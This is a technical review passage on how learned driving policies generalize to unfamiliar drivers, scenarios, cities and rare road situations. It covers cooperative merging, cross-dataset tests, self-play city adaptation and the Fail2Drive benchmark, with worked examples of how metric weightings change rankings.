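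Training lasts 10,000 episodes, or about eight hours on one graphics processor. One car learns at a time while the other three keep a frozen copy of the policy, then switch to the new version. If all four learned at once, each would be practising in traffic that kept changing. The researchers repeated the training several times to check that it led to similar policies.

Eight policies in eight conditions give a matrix of 64 results, with the repeats of the training conditions on the diagonal.

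### A reward for making room

A car whose reward depends only on its own progress has no reason to slow down for somebody on a ramp. Valiente and colleagues therefore include other vehicles in each car's reward. Slightly simplified, it is:

R = cos φ × r_own + sin φ × (r_others + r_missions)

- r_own measures the car's own driving, including its speed and any crash.
- r_others measures the same things for the vehicles around it. Each vehicle's contribution shrinks with distance, so a close neighbour counts for more.
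- r_missions is a bonus for each nearby vehicle that has just completed a merge or exit, and it also shrinks with distance.
- φ sets the balance. At 0° the car is purely selfish, and at 90° only the other vehicles count.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down lowers a car's own reward by 1 unit and the merge this allows raises other drivers' reward by 3. A selfish car (φ = 0°) gets −1 for slowing down, so it learns not to. At φ = 45°, it gets 0.71 × (−1 + 3), or about 1.4, so it learns to slow down. The two effects balance at about 18°, where 3 sin φ equals cos φ.

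The researchers tuned φ to a value between the extremes. With that value, altruistic cars did better than selfish ones, and their advantage grew as the simulated humans became more aggressive.

One altruistic car is not enough, however. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, a book chapter by largely the same group, compared a team of altruistic cars with a single altruistic car that had selfish partners. These are the shares of episodes with a crash:

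| | Aggressive drivers | Moderate drivers | Conservative drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated cars altruistic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Only one altruistic | 24.1% | 17.4% | 2.3% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the cars need to coordinate, which is fair, although they built the scenarios to require coordination. The matrix also leaves out one kind of unseen condition, the policies of the other automated cars. The (f, b) notation covers only the scenario and the human drivers, and the other automated cars in the matrix always run copies of the policy under test. On a real highway, those cars might come from another manufacturer. In the table, changing their policies raised the crash rate among aggressive drivers from almost zero to nearly one episode in four.

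### A check that blocks risky actions

Before the car acts, a hand-written safety check simulates the learned policy's chosen action a few steps ahead and computes the time to collision with each vehicle in range. If any of these times falls below a threshold, the check blocks the action.

When the check blocks an action in training, the program stores that action with a penalty and the car tries one of the remaining actions. The policy can then learn from the mistake without a crash. In testing, the car takes the safe action with the highest estimated reward. If no action is safe, it takes the one with the best safety score. The check does not always pick the safest action, because Valiente and colleagues expected that to make the cars too conservative and slow traffic.

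The group's earlier version used a similar network without the check. Among aggressive drivers, it had a crash in 3.1% of episodes, compared with 0.2% for the full system. The two may differ in other ways, so the check may not account for the whole improvement, but it probably prevents many crashes.

The safety check works the same way whichever drivers a policy was trained among. If a policy picks a dangerous action because the traffic is new to it, the check may block the action before it causes a crash. The matrix therefore measures the policy and the check together, and probably understates how much the policy's performance would drop among unfamiliar drivers without the check.

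The check can't prevent every crash because it controls only the automated cars, while the crash measure counts any episode with a crash. If nobody makes room, the mission vehicle can hit another simulated human driver's car without any automated car doing something the check would block. This could explain how the crash rate reached 24% in the test with selfish partners, assuming the check was still on.

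### Which training transferred

Policies did best in the conditions they were trained in. Those trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones did worst. Policies trained among moderate drivers, or among a mixture of all three styles, transferred better. Policies trained on merging could also handle exits, and vice versa.

Moving from conservative to aggressive traffic hurt the policies' performance more than moving the other way. Valiente and colleagues attribute this to policies learning to rely on conservative drivers to yield.

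Snapshots in the chapter of how the policies drive give some further evidence for this. Among aggressive drivers, the car responsible for the gap slows down and holds back the traffic behind it. Among moderate drivers, it brakes briefly and then accelerates away, so it loses less progress. Among conservative drivers, it just accelerates, because there is already enough space.

If these habits were carried into the wrong traffic, a car that accelerates among aggressive drivers would leave the mission vehicle without a gap. A car that slows down among conservative drivers would open an unnecessary gap, which wastes time but is much less likely to cause a crash. The researchers do not describe this second case, but it would explain the asymmetry.

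"Yielding" may be a misleading word, since IDM and MOBIL never make a driver open a gap for a car on a ramp. The policy may have learned to rely on the long gaps that conservative drivers leave anyway.

A related experiment by Valiente and colleagues fits this reading. They varied the car-following settings, which include the gaps, separately from the lane-change settings, which include politeness. The advantage of altruistic cars over selfish ones grew with both kinds of aggressiveness, but more with the car-following kind. They attribute this to their scenarios involving more speeding up and slowing down than lane changing. A more direct test would give aggressive drivers the conservative gaps and leave their other settings alone. If policies trained in conservative traffic then did well, gap length would be the main cause.

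The good results from moderate training are better evidence of generalization than those from mixed training, which already includes some aggressive drivers. A policy trained only among moderate drivers has encountered neither aggressive nor conservative drivers before its tests. However, the moderate settings lie between the other two, so this policy faces a smaller change than one trained at one extreme and tested at the other.

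### How the adaptation error trades crashes for distance

Valiente and colleagues summarize each cell of the matrix in one number, the adaptation error:

A_error = w_s × C + w_e × 100 × (1 − DT/DT_max)

C is the percentage of episodes with a crash. DT is the average distance the vehicles travel, and DT_max is the maximum distance for that test condition. The weights are w_s = 2/3 for safety and w_e = 1/3 for efficiency. The researchers point out that these weights favour safety, and the safety weight is larger, but two percentage points of extra distance cancel out one more crash per 100 episodes. The crash raises the error by 2/3, and each percentage point of distance lowers it by 1/3.

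Here are two invented policies:

| | Episodes with a crash | Share of maximum distance | Adaptation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 70% | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 30 = 11.3 |
| Policy B | 10% | 95% | 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 5 = 8.3 |

B has the lower error even though it crashes five times as often.

The break-even weight is the value of w_s at which the two policies tie. With w_e = 1 − w_s, the errors are equal when:

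2w_s + 30(1 − w_s) = 10w_s + 5(1 − w_s)

25(1 − w_s) = 8w_s

w_s = 25/33 ≈ 0.76

B wins below this weight and A wins above it:

| Safety weight w_s | Error of A | Error of B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 7.5 | B |
| 0.67 | 11.3 | 8.3 | B |
| 0.76 | 8.8 | 8.8 | tie |
| 0.90 | 4.8 | 9.5 | A |

When one policy is safer and the other gets further, the break-even weight is ΔL / (ΔL + ΔC), where ΔL is the difference in lost distance and ΔC is the difference in crashes, both in percentage points. If one policy is better on both measures, it ranks higher at every weight between 0 and 1.

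The weight given to a crash is easier to judge as a distance. Over 100 episodes, two percentage points of distance add up to twice DT_max, so one crash counts as much as two whole episodes in which no vehicle moves. If DT_max is around 400 m, that is about 800 m of driving.

That penalty seems far too small if a simulated crash stands for a real one. For a crash to count as much as k motionless episodes, the safety weight has to be k/(k + 1), which is 0.990 for 100 episodes and 0.999 for 1,000. With weights like these, distance would mainly separate policies that crash about equally often. But rankings would then depend on very small differences in crash rates, which take many test episodes to measure.

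The real penalty for a crash is probably a bit higher than two episodes of distance, because a crash also cuts its own episode short. In training, a collision ends the episode, and the tests presumably work the same way. If crashes happen halfway through on average, each one loses another half-episode of distance. Policy B could fit this pattern, covering the full distance in the 90% of episodes without a crash and half of it in the other 10%, which averages to 95%.

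The weights also affect how asymmetric the matrix looks. Suppose that moving a policy from conservative to aggressive traffic adds 10 points of crashes, and moving it the other way loses 10 points of distance. With the published weights, the first move adds 6.7 to the error and the second adds 3.3. Swapping the weights would reverse the asymmetry, even though the driving would be the same.

The error also doesn't measure whether the mission vehicle completes its mission. In principle, the automated cars could keep the highway moving by leaving the mission vehicle no gap to merge into. If DT averages over all 22 cars, one car stuck on the ramp lowers it by at most about 4.5%, which adds only 1.5 points to the error. The researchers do report mission failures in a separate comparison of five systems, where the failure rate is never higher than the crash rate. These systems therefore don't seem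 to have learned to block the mission vehicle.

### Trying other weights on the published numbers

The study gives separate matrices for crashes and for distance, so readers can replace the 2/3 and 1/3 weights with their own or look for cells where one policy is both safer and faster.

The comparison of five systems allows the same exercise, and one of its results depends on the weights. The full system of Valiente and colleagues and their earlier version did clearly better among aggressive drivers than the other three systems, which had crashes in 15–31% of episodes. This is how the best two compare:

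| | Aggressive drivers | Moderate drivers | Conservative drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version: crashes | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Earlier version: distance | 359 m | 341 m | 284 m |
| Full system: crashes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Full system: distance | 397 m | 354 m | 281 m |

Among aggressive and moderate drivers, the full system crashes less and travels farther, so it is better however the two measures are weighted. Among conservative drivers, it avoids the few remaining crashes but travels 3 m less.

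The comparison doesn't include adaptation errors, and calculating them requires assuming a value for DT_max. If DT_max is 284 m, the longer of the two distances, the error is 0.35 for the full system and 0.20 for the earlier version, so the earlier version scores better even though it crashes. The break-even weight is 0.78. With the published weights, the earlier version scores better for any DT_max below 500 m.

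The difference is too small to show which version drives better among conservative drivers. In 1,000 episodes, it would mean three crashes for one version and none for the other, which could easily be chance. But the safer version did worse here in real figures, as policy A did in the invented ones.

The choice of DT_max also affects comparisons between kinds of traffic. The full system covered 397 m among aggressive drivers and 281 m among conservative ones, who keep longer gaps and accelerate more gently. With a single maximum of 397 m, the conservative result would count as a 29% loss of distance and get an error of 9.7 even with no crashes. A separate maximum for each condition avoids this. But if that maximum is the best distance any tested policy achieved, adding one faster policy would raise the error of all the others in that condition.

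### Whether the results confirm adaptability

Valiente and colleagues predicted that altruistic cars could adapt to different drivers and scenarios without making traffic worse overall, and that errors would be lowest where the test was most like the training. They conclude that the matrix confirms both predictions.

The claim about adapting is hard to assess because the researchers did not set an error above which a policy counts as failing to adapt. They report that policies trained in conservative traffic did poorly among aggressive drivers. A safer conclusion is that policies with moderate or mixed training adapted reasonably well to these eight conditions. The researchers come close to this conclusion when they advise choosing training conditions to suit the intended use.

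The matrix also covers only altruistic cars. Finding out whether altruism makes a policy more adaptable would require testing selfish cars in the same 64 combinations and comparing the losses.

Policies did well in the type of traffic they were trained in, which supports the claim about similarity, but the asymmetry fits it less well. If only similarity mattered, moving a policy from conservative to aggressive traffic should hurt it about as much as the reverse. This kind of policy can cope with aggressive traffic, since the full system had crashes in only 0.2% of episodes there, so the difficulty of that traffic probably doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself. What a policy learns to rely on other drivers to do also seems to matter.

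Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that their driver models do not come from human data and that they tested only two scenarios, which they chose partly for their similarity. In both, a car needs a gap in moving traffic, so it is not very surprising that a policy for one works in the other. The result is little evidence of how a policy would perform at junctions or roundabouts.

Better driver models might not be enough, either. According to the chapter, models learned from traffic without automated cars may be inaccurate once people encounter such cars, and drivers could take advantage of overly cautious ones. A driver who notices that automated cars always make room may start to push in. The simulated drivers have fixed settings, so they can't learn to do this.

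A policy that transfers badly may need only a little further training. In another experiment, Valiente and colleagues trained merging policies from scratch, from a policy that could already drive on a highway, and from one that could already handle exits. They did the same for exiting. The pretrained policies learned faster and ended up performing about as well as those trained from scratch. These tests were not zero-shot, and they changed the task rather than the drivers' style.

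### Related experiments

The chapter reprints the three matrices with the same weights, so it is not an independent check. The closest work by other groups varies the scenario or the traffic but does not combine the two in this way.

*Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares policies trained on highway driving, on merging and on both. This comparison can show whether one policy can learn both tasks, which is a different question from how well a policy trained only on highway driving can merge.

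The study also reports the average distance between collisions, which needs no weights and corrects for differences in speed and episode length. If DT_max is 400 m, policy A covers 28 km in 100 episodes with two crashes, or 14 km per crash. Policy B covers 38 km with ten crashes, or 3.8 km per crash. A now looks much better, but a policy that drove very slowly might look better still, so speed needs a separate measure.

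Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, tested a freeway policy in randomly generated situations it had not encountered before, with and without driver imperfections and measurement errors. Some simulated drivers wanted to go faster than the automated car and some slower. Driver imperfections make behavior vary around one driving style, whereas aggressive drivers differ from that style consistently. A policy could therefore cope well with the imperfections and still depend on long gaps in traffic.

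*Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (2023) partly supplies the missing human data. It uses recorded merges from Interstate 80 in the US to check its predictions of human drivers' actions. For its simulations, it models drivers with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and varies the parameters from conservative to aggressive. Repeating the matrix with these drivers in place of the hand-set styles would show whether the asymmetry depends on the gaps that IDM leaves. Dangerous encounters may still be scarce in the training data, though. In one simulated dataset, where the automated car follows a safe strategy, only 1% of the situations are unsafe merges.

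## Roads and cities absent from the training data

Cars have to handle many situations besides merging and exiting, so testing a policy on unfamiliar roads in general takes many more road layouts. Researchers either generate these layouts with a program or take them from recordings of real cities.

### Roads assembled from blocks

In 2020, CARLA had only about ten towns, all built by hand. PGDrive, a simulator from the same year, generates its roads instead. Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, describe seven kinds of block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. The program builds a map as follows:

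1. It picks a kind of block at random and draws random values for settings such as length, curvature and number of lanes.
2. It rotates the block so that one of its open ends fits an open end of the map.
3. If the block would cross an existing road, the program discards it and tries another. After a fixed number of failed tries, it also removes the previous block and continues from there.
4. It stops when the map has the requested number of blocks.

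The simulator then adds cars that follow IDM. The default density is 0.1 vehicles per lane per 10 m, or 30 cars on a kilometre of three-lane road.

A given random seed always produces the same map, so training and test maps are easy to keep apart. Li and colleagues made seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000, and trained policies on them with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. They tested all the policies on the same held-out maps.

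Policies trained on a single map did well on that map and much worse on held-out maps. As the number of training maps grew, the success rate on held-out maps kept rising, while crashes and road departures fell. With the largest training sets, performance on held-out maps was about the same as on training maps. (Li and colleagues plot these success and crash rates as curves and don't tabulate them.) The gap closed partly because performance on the training maps fell as their number grew, so the change in the gap overstates the improvement on held-out maps.

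Policies trained on 100 maps of three blocks each did better on new three-block maps than policies trained on 300 single blocks. Both groups had practised on 300 blocks and could solve their own training maps, but the second group had not practised getting from one kind of road to the next.

Varying traffic density during training had a similar effect. Policies trained at densities between 0 and 0.4 did better than policies trained only at 0.1, even when tested at 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group was trained on.

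All these held-out maps come from the generator that made the training maps, so they are unseen only in the weaker sense. MetaDrive, the successor to PGDrive, allows a harder test because it can also import recorded roads and traffic. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) tested policies trained on generated maps in 100 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. Training on more generated maps did not improve results in these scenarios, although it had greatly improved results on new generated maps.

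In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the training set at 100 scenarios and varied the share of real ones from none to all. Success on the real test scenarios rose with that share. A thousand generated maps may differ in many ways and still all lack something that real roads have. But the generated maps also had IDM drivers while the real ones had replayed traffic, so the roads may not be the whole explanation.

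### Training on one dataset and testing on another

V-Max, a newer research framework, supports training and testing on several datasets of recorded driving. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained policies with SAC on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, on nuPlan (a dataset from US cities and Singapore) or on both, then tested each policy on both datasets.

Each scenario lasts nine seconds, and the other vehicles replay their recordings. Accuracy is the percentage of scenarios that the ego vehicle completes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. Progress is the distance it covers as a percentage of what the recorded human covered. The V-Max score is a composite with gates for these failures and a few others. The results are averages over three training runs, and the ± figures show how much the runs varied:

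| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy | Collisions | Off-road | Progress | V-Max score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 97.26% ± 0.28 | 1.76% | 0.83% | 165% | 0.86 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 76.81% ± 1.53 | 7.30% | 1.30% | 164% | 0.67 |
| Waymo | Both | 96.24% ± 0.68 | 2.49% | 0.98% | 172% | 0.85 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 87.73% ± 0.64 | 1.89% | 2.66% | 309% | 0.76 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 95.33% ± 0.42 | 2.27% | 1.86% | 320% | 0.82 |
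| nuPlan | Both | 95.38% ± 0.71 | 2.04% | 1.98% | 316% | 0.82 |
| Both | Waymo | 94.21% ± 0.05 | 1.80% | 1.42% | 211% | 0.83 |
| Both | nuPlan | 82.76% ± 1.16 | 5.69% | 1.47% | 214% | 0.72 |
| Both | Both | 95.97% ± 0.68 | 2.35% | 1.29% | 218% | 0.84 |

The generalisation gap in accuracy is 9.5 points (97.3 − 87.7) for the Waymo-trained policies, a relative drop of 10%, and 18.5 points (95.3 − 76.8) for the nuPlan-trained ones, a relative drop of 19%.

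These gaps include any difference in difficulty between the datasets. Comparing policies on the same test scenarios removes that difference. On the Waymo scenarios, policies trained on nuPlan score 20.5 points lower than those trained on Waymo. On the nuPlan scenarios, policies trained on Waymo score 7.6 points lower than those trained on nuPlan. By either comparison, policies trained on Waymo therefore transferred better to the other dataset.

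Joint training recovered 19.4 of the 20.5 points of accuracy lost on Waymo and all 7.6 lost on nuPlan. The failure rate on Waymo was 3.8%, compared with 2.7% after training on Waymo alone. With three runs of each kind, some of that difference could be chance.

This result shows that one network can learn two kinds of data with little loss of performance. Charraut and colleagues describe it as improved generalisation, but the policy trained on both datasets, so neither was new to it. A test on a third dataset is needed to show whether such a policy also copes better with unfamiliar data. This should be feasible, since V-Max supports other datasets, such as Argoverse 2.

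Judging from the accuracies, about 68% of the scenarios in the combined test come from Waymo, which favours the Waymo-trained policies. If the two datasets counted equally, those policies' accuracy would be 92.5% instead of 94.2%.

The table has no column for running red lights, but subtracting collisions and road departures from total failures gives a minimum rate. The nuPlan-trained policies failed in 23.2% of the Waymo scenarios. Collisions and road departures account for at most 8.6 percentage points of that, so running red lights accounts for at least 14.6. For the Waymo-trained policies on nuPlan, running red lights accounts for at least 7.7 of 12.3 points. On the data the policies had trained on, the same subtraction leaves only about 0.2 and 0.5 points.

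So most of the loss, in both directions, comes from traffic lights. The two datasets may record the positions or states of lights differently, which would lower a policy's performance even on identical roads. Unfamiliar streets alone seem unlikely to change how a policy responds to a red light. Charraut and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

### Adapting a policy with only the new city's map

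Companies that expand to a new city usually record human driving there first, which is slow and expensive. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a different group from the one behind HAD-Gen, tried to do without these recordings. Their method, NOMAD, works like this for a move from Boston to Singapore:

1. A network learns to drive by imitation from 3,200 recorded scenarios in Boston.
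2. A program takes 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map and places cars on the lanes at random. The number of cars depends on the typical traffic density and their starting speeds on the local speed limit. Each car gets a goal further along its lane or a connecting one, about nine seconds away at its starting speed.
3. The program does this eight times for each piece of map, which gives 25,600 practice scenarios.
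4. Copies of the Boston policy drive all the cars and continue to learn by self-play. A car receives +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
5. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the Boston policy.
6. After a billion steps of practice, the researchers have a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, to choose from.

The penalty in step 5 preserves what the network learned from human drivers. In any situation, each policy gives a probability to every possible movement a. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

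D = Σ p_old(a) × log[p_old(a) / p_new(a)]

Suppose the Boston policy is equally likely to brake or to keep its speed. D is zero if the new policy is too, 0.51 if it brakes only 10% of the time, and 1.61 if it brakes only 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore large when the new policy almost never does something the old policy often did, and training will produce such a policy only if the change brings enough reward.

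Self-play in Singapore without this penalty, and without the Boston policy as a starting point, reached about 99% success but produced less realistic driving. Self-play on Boston roads alone helped somewhat in Singapore, but far less than self-play on the Singapore map. This comparison is the best evidence that the new map contributed to the gain, rather than more training alone.

The method needs no recorded trajectories from the new city, but in this experiment Wang and colleagues used the Singapore recordings to estimate traffic density. Their map also had no speed limits, so they substituted the highest starting speed among the recorded vehicles on each piece of map. They argue that traffic sensors and posted limits could supply the same information. Moderate errors in density made almost no difference, but large ones lowered the success rate.

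### How much adaptation improved success and realism

The test used 800 other recorded scenarios from Singapore. A car succeeds if it comes within two metres of its goal in nine seconds. Realism is the Waymo score for how closely the simulated driving matches the Singapore recordings.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston, no adaptation | 42.3% | 0.680 |
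| Imitation in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, selected checkpoints | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded driving, in the simulator's movement steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

Recorded human driving succeeds only 88.3% of the time because the simulator rounds each movement to one of a limited number of values. NOMAD's higher figure therefore doesn't mean it drives better than people.

Self-play mostly fixed weaknesses that a policy trained on local drivers also had, so much of the gain has little to do with moving between cities. A policy trained from the start to imitate Singapore drivers still failed 44.5% of the time, only 13 points less often than the policy from Boston. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of recordings, since imitation needs a lot of data. A policy given both local recordings and self-play did only modestly better than NOMAD, so the recordings added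 little once a policy could practise on the map.

The method also worked in other cities. In transfer from Singapore to Boston, the success rate rose from 37% to between 72% and 89%, depending on the checkpoint. In transfer from Singapore to Pittsburgh, the selected checkpoints reached 80–86%.

The reasons for failure are informative:

| | Boston to Singapore, before | After | Singapore to Boston, before | After |
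|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

Some cars both collided and left the road, so they count in two rows. The biggest improvement in Singapore was in staying on the road. The table leaves out some bad driving because the simulator lets a car continue after a collision or road departure, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal counts as a success.

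In Singapore, the adapted policy's total realism score rose, but its movement became less realistic. The map component of the score rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87, the interaction component hardly changed, and the movement component fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The policy stayed on the road much more like a human driver, but it accelerated and steered less like one.

### Why the result is a set of policies

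During self-play, success kept improving after realism had peaked. Wang and colleagues therefore report a Pareto frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. These are three checkpoints from the frontier for Singapore, averaged over five training runs:

| Checkpoint | Success | Realism |
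|---|---|---|
| 3710 | 87.3% | 0.771 |
| 4800 | 92.7% | 0.764 |
| 7400 | 94.3% | 0.758 |

Each of the three has an advantage the others lack, so choosing the best one requires deciding how much realism to trade for a point of success. All three outperform the unadapted Boston policy on both measures, so ranking them above it doesn't require that decision.

The two measures can be combined into one score, w × success + (1 − w) × realism, with success as a fraction. Checkpoint 7400 has 0.070 more success than checkpoint 3710 and 0.013 less realism, so it scores higher when w is above 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.070), or about 0.16. That includes almost any weight people are likely to choose.

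But the two scales are hard to compare. In Singapore, even random movement scores 0.407 for realism, and recorded driving scores 0.806. If realism is rescaled so that these two values become 0 and 1, the difference of 0.013 becomes 0.033 and the break-even weight doubles to 0.32, although the policies are the same. Reporting the frontier lets readers apply their own weights.

Small differences in realism along the frontier mean little, because neighbouring checkpoints often differ by only 0.001, while the five runs of a single checkpoint typically vary by 0.002 to 0.004. Measuring realism also requires recordings of local drivers, which the method is supposed to do without. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint with the highest success rate, since the loss of realism is small. This seems reasonable for a simulation study, but less so for a real car, whose passengers would notice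 the harsher movements.

### Roads, recordings and driving habits change together

A new city has different junctions and lane widths, and its drivers may leave different gaps or yield in different places. If the data come from another company, the sensors, map format and choice of scenarios change as well. One or more of these differences could cause a drop in performance.

V-Max compares policies across datasets that differ in their cities, traffic and scenario selection all at once. Every policy covered a little over three times the human driver's distance on nuPlan and about 1.7 times on Waymo, regardless of its training data. The recorded drivers in nuPlan were probably slow or stationary more often than those in Waymo, which could reflect any of these differences.

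Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because all their recordings come from nuPlan. In their main test, the policy also drives all the other cars in every city. The result therefore mostly concerns Singapore's roads, specifically those in the one-north district, and gives little evidence of how the policy would drive among Singapore's drivers. Traffic was also light, with a median of three vehicles per scenario.

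In another test, the other cars replayed recorded human trajectories. The adapted policy succeeded less often than it did among copies of itself, but still much more often than the unadapted policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had come to depend on other cars responding to it. Replayed cars differ from copies both in how they drive and in never reacting, so this test can't isolate the effect of local driving habits either.

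The researchers examined one difference by itself, the side of the road on which traffic drives. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, but this explains little of the overall loss. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the success rate of the unadapted Boston policy rose only slightly. The adaptation also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right. The difference can still matter a great deal in individual cases. In one example, a Singapore-trained car drifted into the oncoming lane in Boston and hit another car head-on.

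The same approach could separate roads from drivers. Researchers would fit one driver model to recordings from Boston and another to recordings from Singapore, then run each model on both maps. Here are invented success rates for a policy trained in Boston:

| | Boston drivers | Singapore drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston roads | 90% | 84% |
| Singapore roads | 70% | 50% |

New roads alone lowered performance by 20 points and new drivers alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 40. The remaining 14 points come from the combination, perhaps because the policy can handle an unfamiliar junction only if the other drivers there behave as it expects. A test that only moved the policy from Boston to Singapore would show the 40-point drop but couldn't separate these effects.

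Each cell would also need a reference policy trained under those conditions, because some combinations may be harder for any policy. To measure the effect of the recording method, researchers could train a policy on one dataset and test it on another from the same city. Roads and driving habits would be roughly the same in both, so most of any remaining drop in performance would come from how the companies collected and labelled the data.

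The main difficulty is that the driver models may not transfer to a new city either. A model fitted to Boston traffic has not been trained on Singapore's junctions or on driving on the left. Rule-based drivers with settings fitted to each city would transfer more predictably, but they would miss habits that their formulas can't express, such as who gives way at an unmarked junction. Fail2Drive and interPlan avoid this difficulty by changing individual elements of a scenario while keeping the same city.

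## Rare road situations: Fail2Drive and interPlan

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair share the same stretch of road, starting positions, traffic and goal. One route is familiar, with either a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving, and the other introduces a single change. The pairing rules out the road as the cause when a policy brakes for a pedestrian but hits a deer at the same spot.

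The routes average 219 m and are spread across Town 13, a 100 km² map with residential, industrial and rural areas. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the routes short so that they could trace each failure to one situation.

### Four categories of change

The changed routes come in 17 classes, which fall into four categories. Here is one class from each:

| Category | Familiar route | Changed route | Correct response to the change |
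|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Ordinary road | Construction site beside the road | Drive on as normal |
| Visual, steering | Parked car or construction site in the lane | Unfamiliar object in the lane | Steer around it |
| Visual, speed | Pedestrian crosses | Animal crosses | Brake |
| Behaviour | Ordinary road | Obstacle across the whole road | Stop and wait |

The robustness changes should not affect how a policy drives. They include a mailbox on the centreline, a picture of a child on a bus stop and a crowd standing on the pavement. Standard CARLA shows pedestrians only when they matter to the situation, so a policy may have learned to brake for any pedestrian.

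In the visual categories, the car has to do something it has already learned, but the cue looks different. For example, the car ahead brakes with its brake lights off, or snow covers part of a stop sign. The behaviour category requires actions that are rare or missing in CARLA's training data, such as following people walking along the lane. When the whole road is blocked, the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle.

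Fail2Drive's rules prohibit developers from training their models on its routes, scenario definitions or added objects. Developers may start from models trained on general images and text, even though that training data probably included many examples of some added objects, such as deer.

### Results for seven learned models

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each model three times with different random seeds. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, as in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*.

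| Model | Input | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, changed | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative drop in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
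| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed routes by both measures, but driving scores fell less than success rates. A collision usually turns a success into a failure, while the driving score still gives partial credit for the drive. (TCP's driving score is lower than its success rate. That would be impossible if every success earned full marks, so some infractions must lower the driving score without making the route a failure.)

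The changes also affected the ranking. TransFuser++ ranks fourth of these seven models on Bench2Drive, whose scenarios resemble the familiar routes, but first on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 leads on Bench2Drive and the familiar routes but had the largest drop. The two models' success rates on the changed routes differ by only three percentage points, so their order there is uncertain.

For the breakdown by category, Gerstenecker and colleagues use the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which lies closer to the lower of the two. They concentrate on the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes. These are the relative changes:

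| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Visual, speed | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Visual, steering | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

Percentages like these are unreliable for weak models. UniAD's combined score for steering around unfamiliar obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

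### How the models failed

Many of the failures suggest that the models had learned to respond to particular CARLA objects. At construction sites, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign instead. The site still blocked the lane in both cases.

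PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain its failure to steer around the obstacle. It also swerved for a single mailbox on the centreline, probably because construction cones often stand there. In another case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

All four models handled unfamiliar objects in the lane very badly, even when the objects were large and clearly visible. Their combined scores were between 11 and 23. Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to be the main cause.

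In the most extreme class, a wall blocks the road. Four of the five walls show a printed photograph of a road, and the fifth is plain brick. Each of the four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0. SimLingo tried to change lanes to get around one wall and crashed. At another, it adjusted its path to the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ didn't stop either, even though its lidar measures distance, which a photograph should not affect.

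SimLingo did particularly poorly behind people walking in the lane, where it collided in 87% of runs. It correctly slowed down but hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo can also generate text describing its driving, and this text often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

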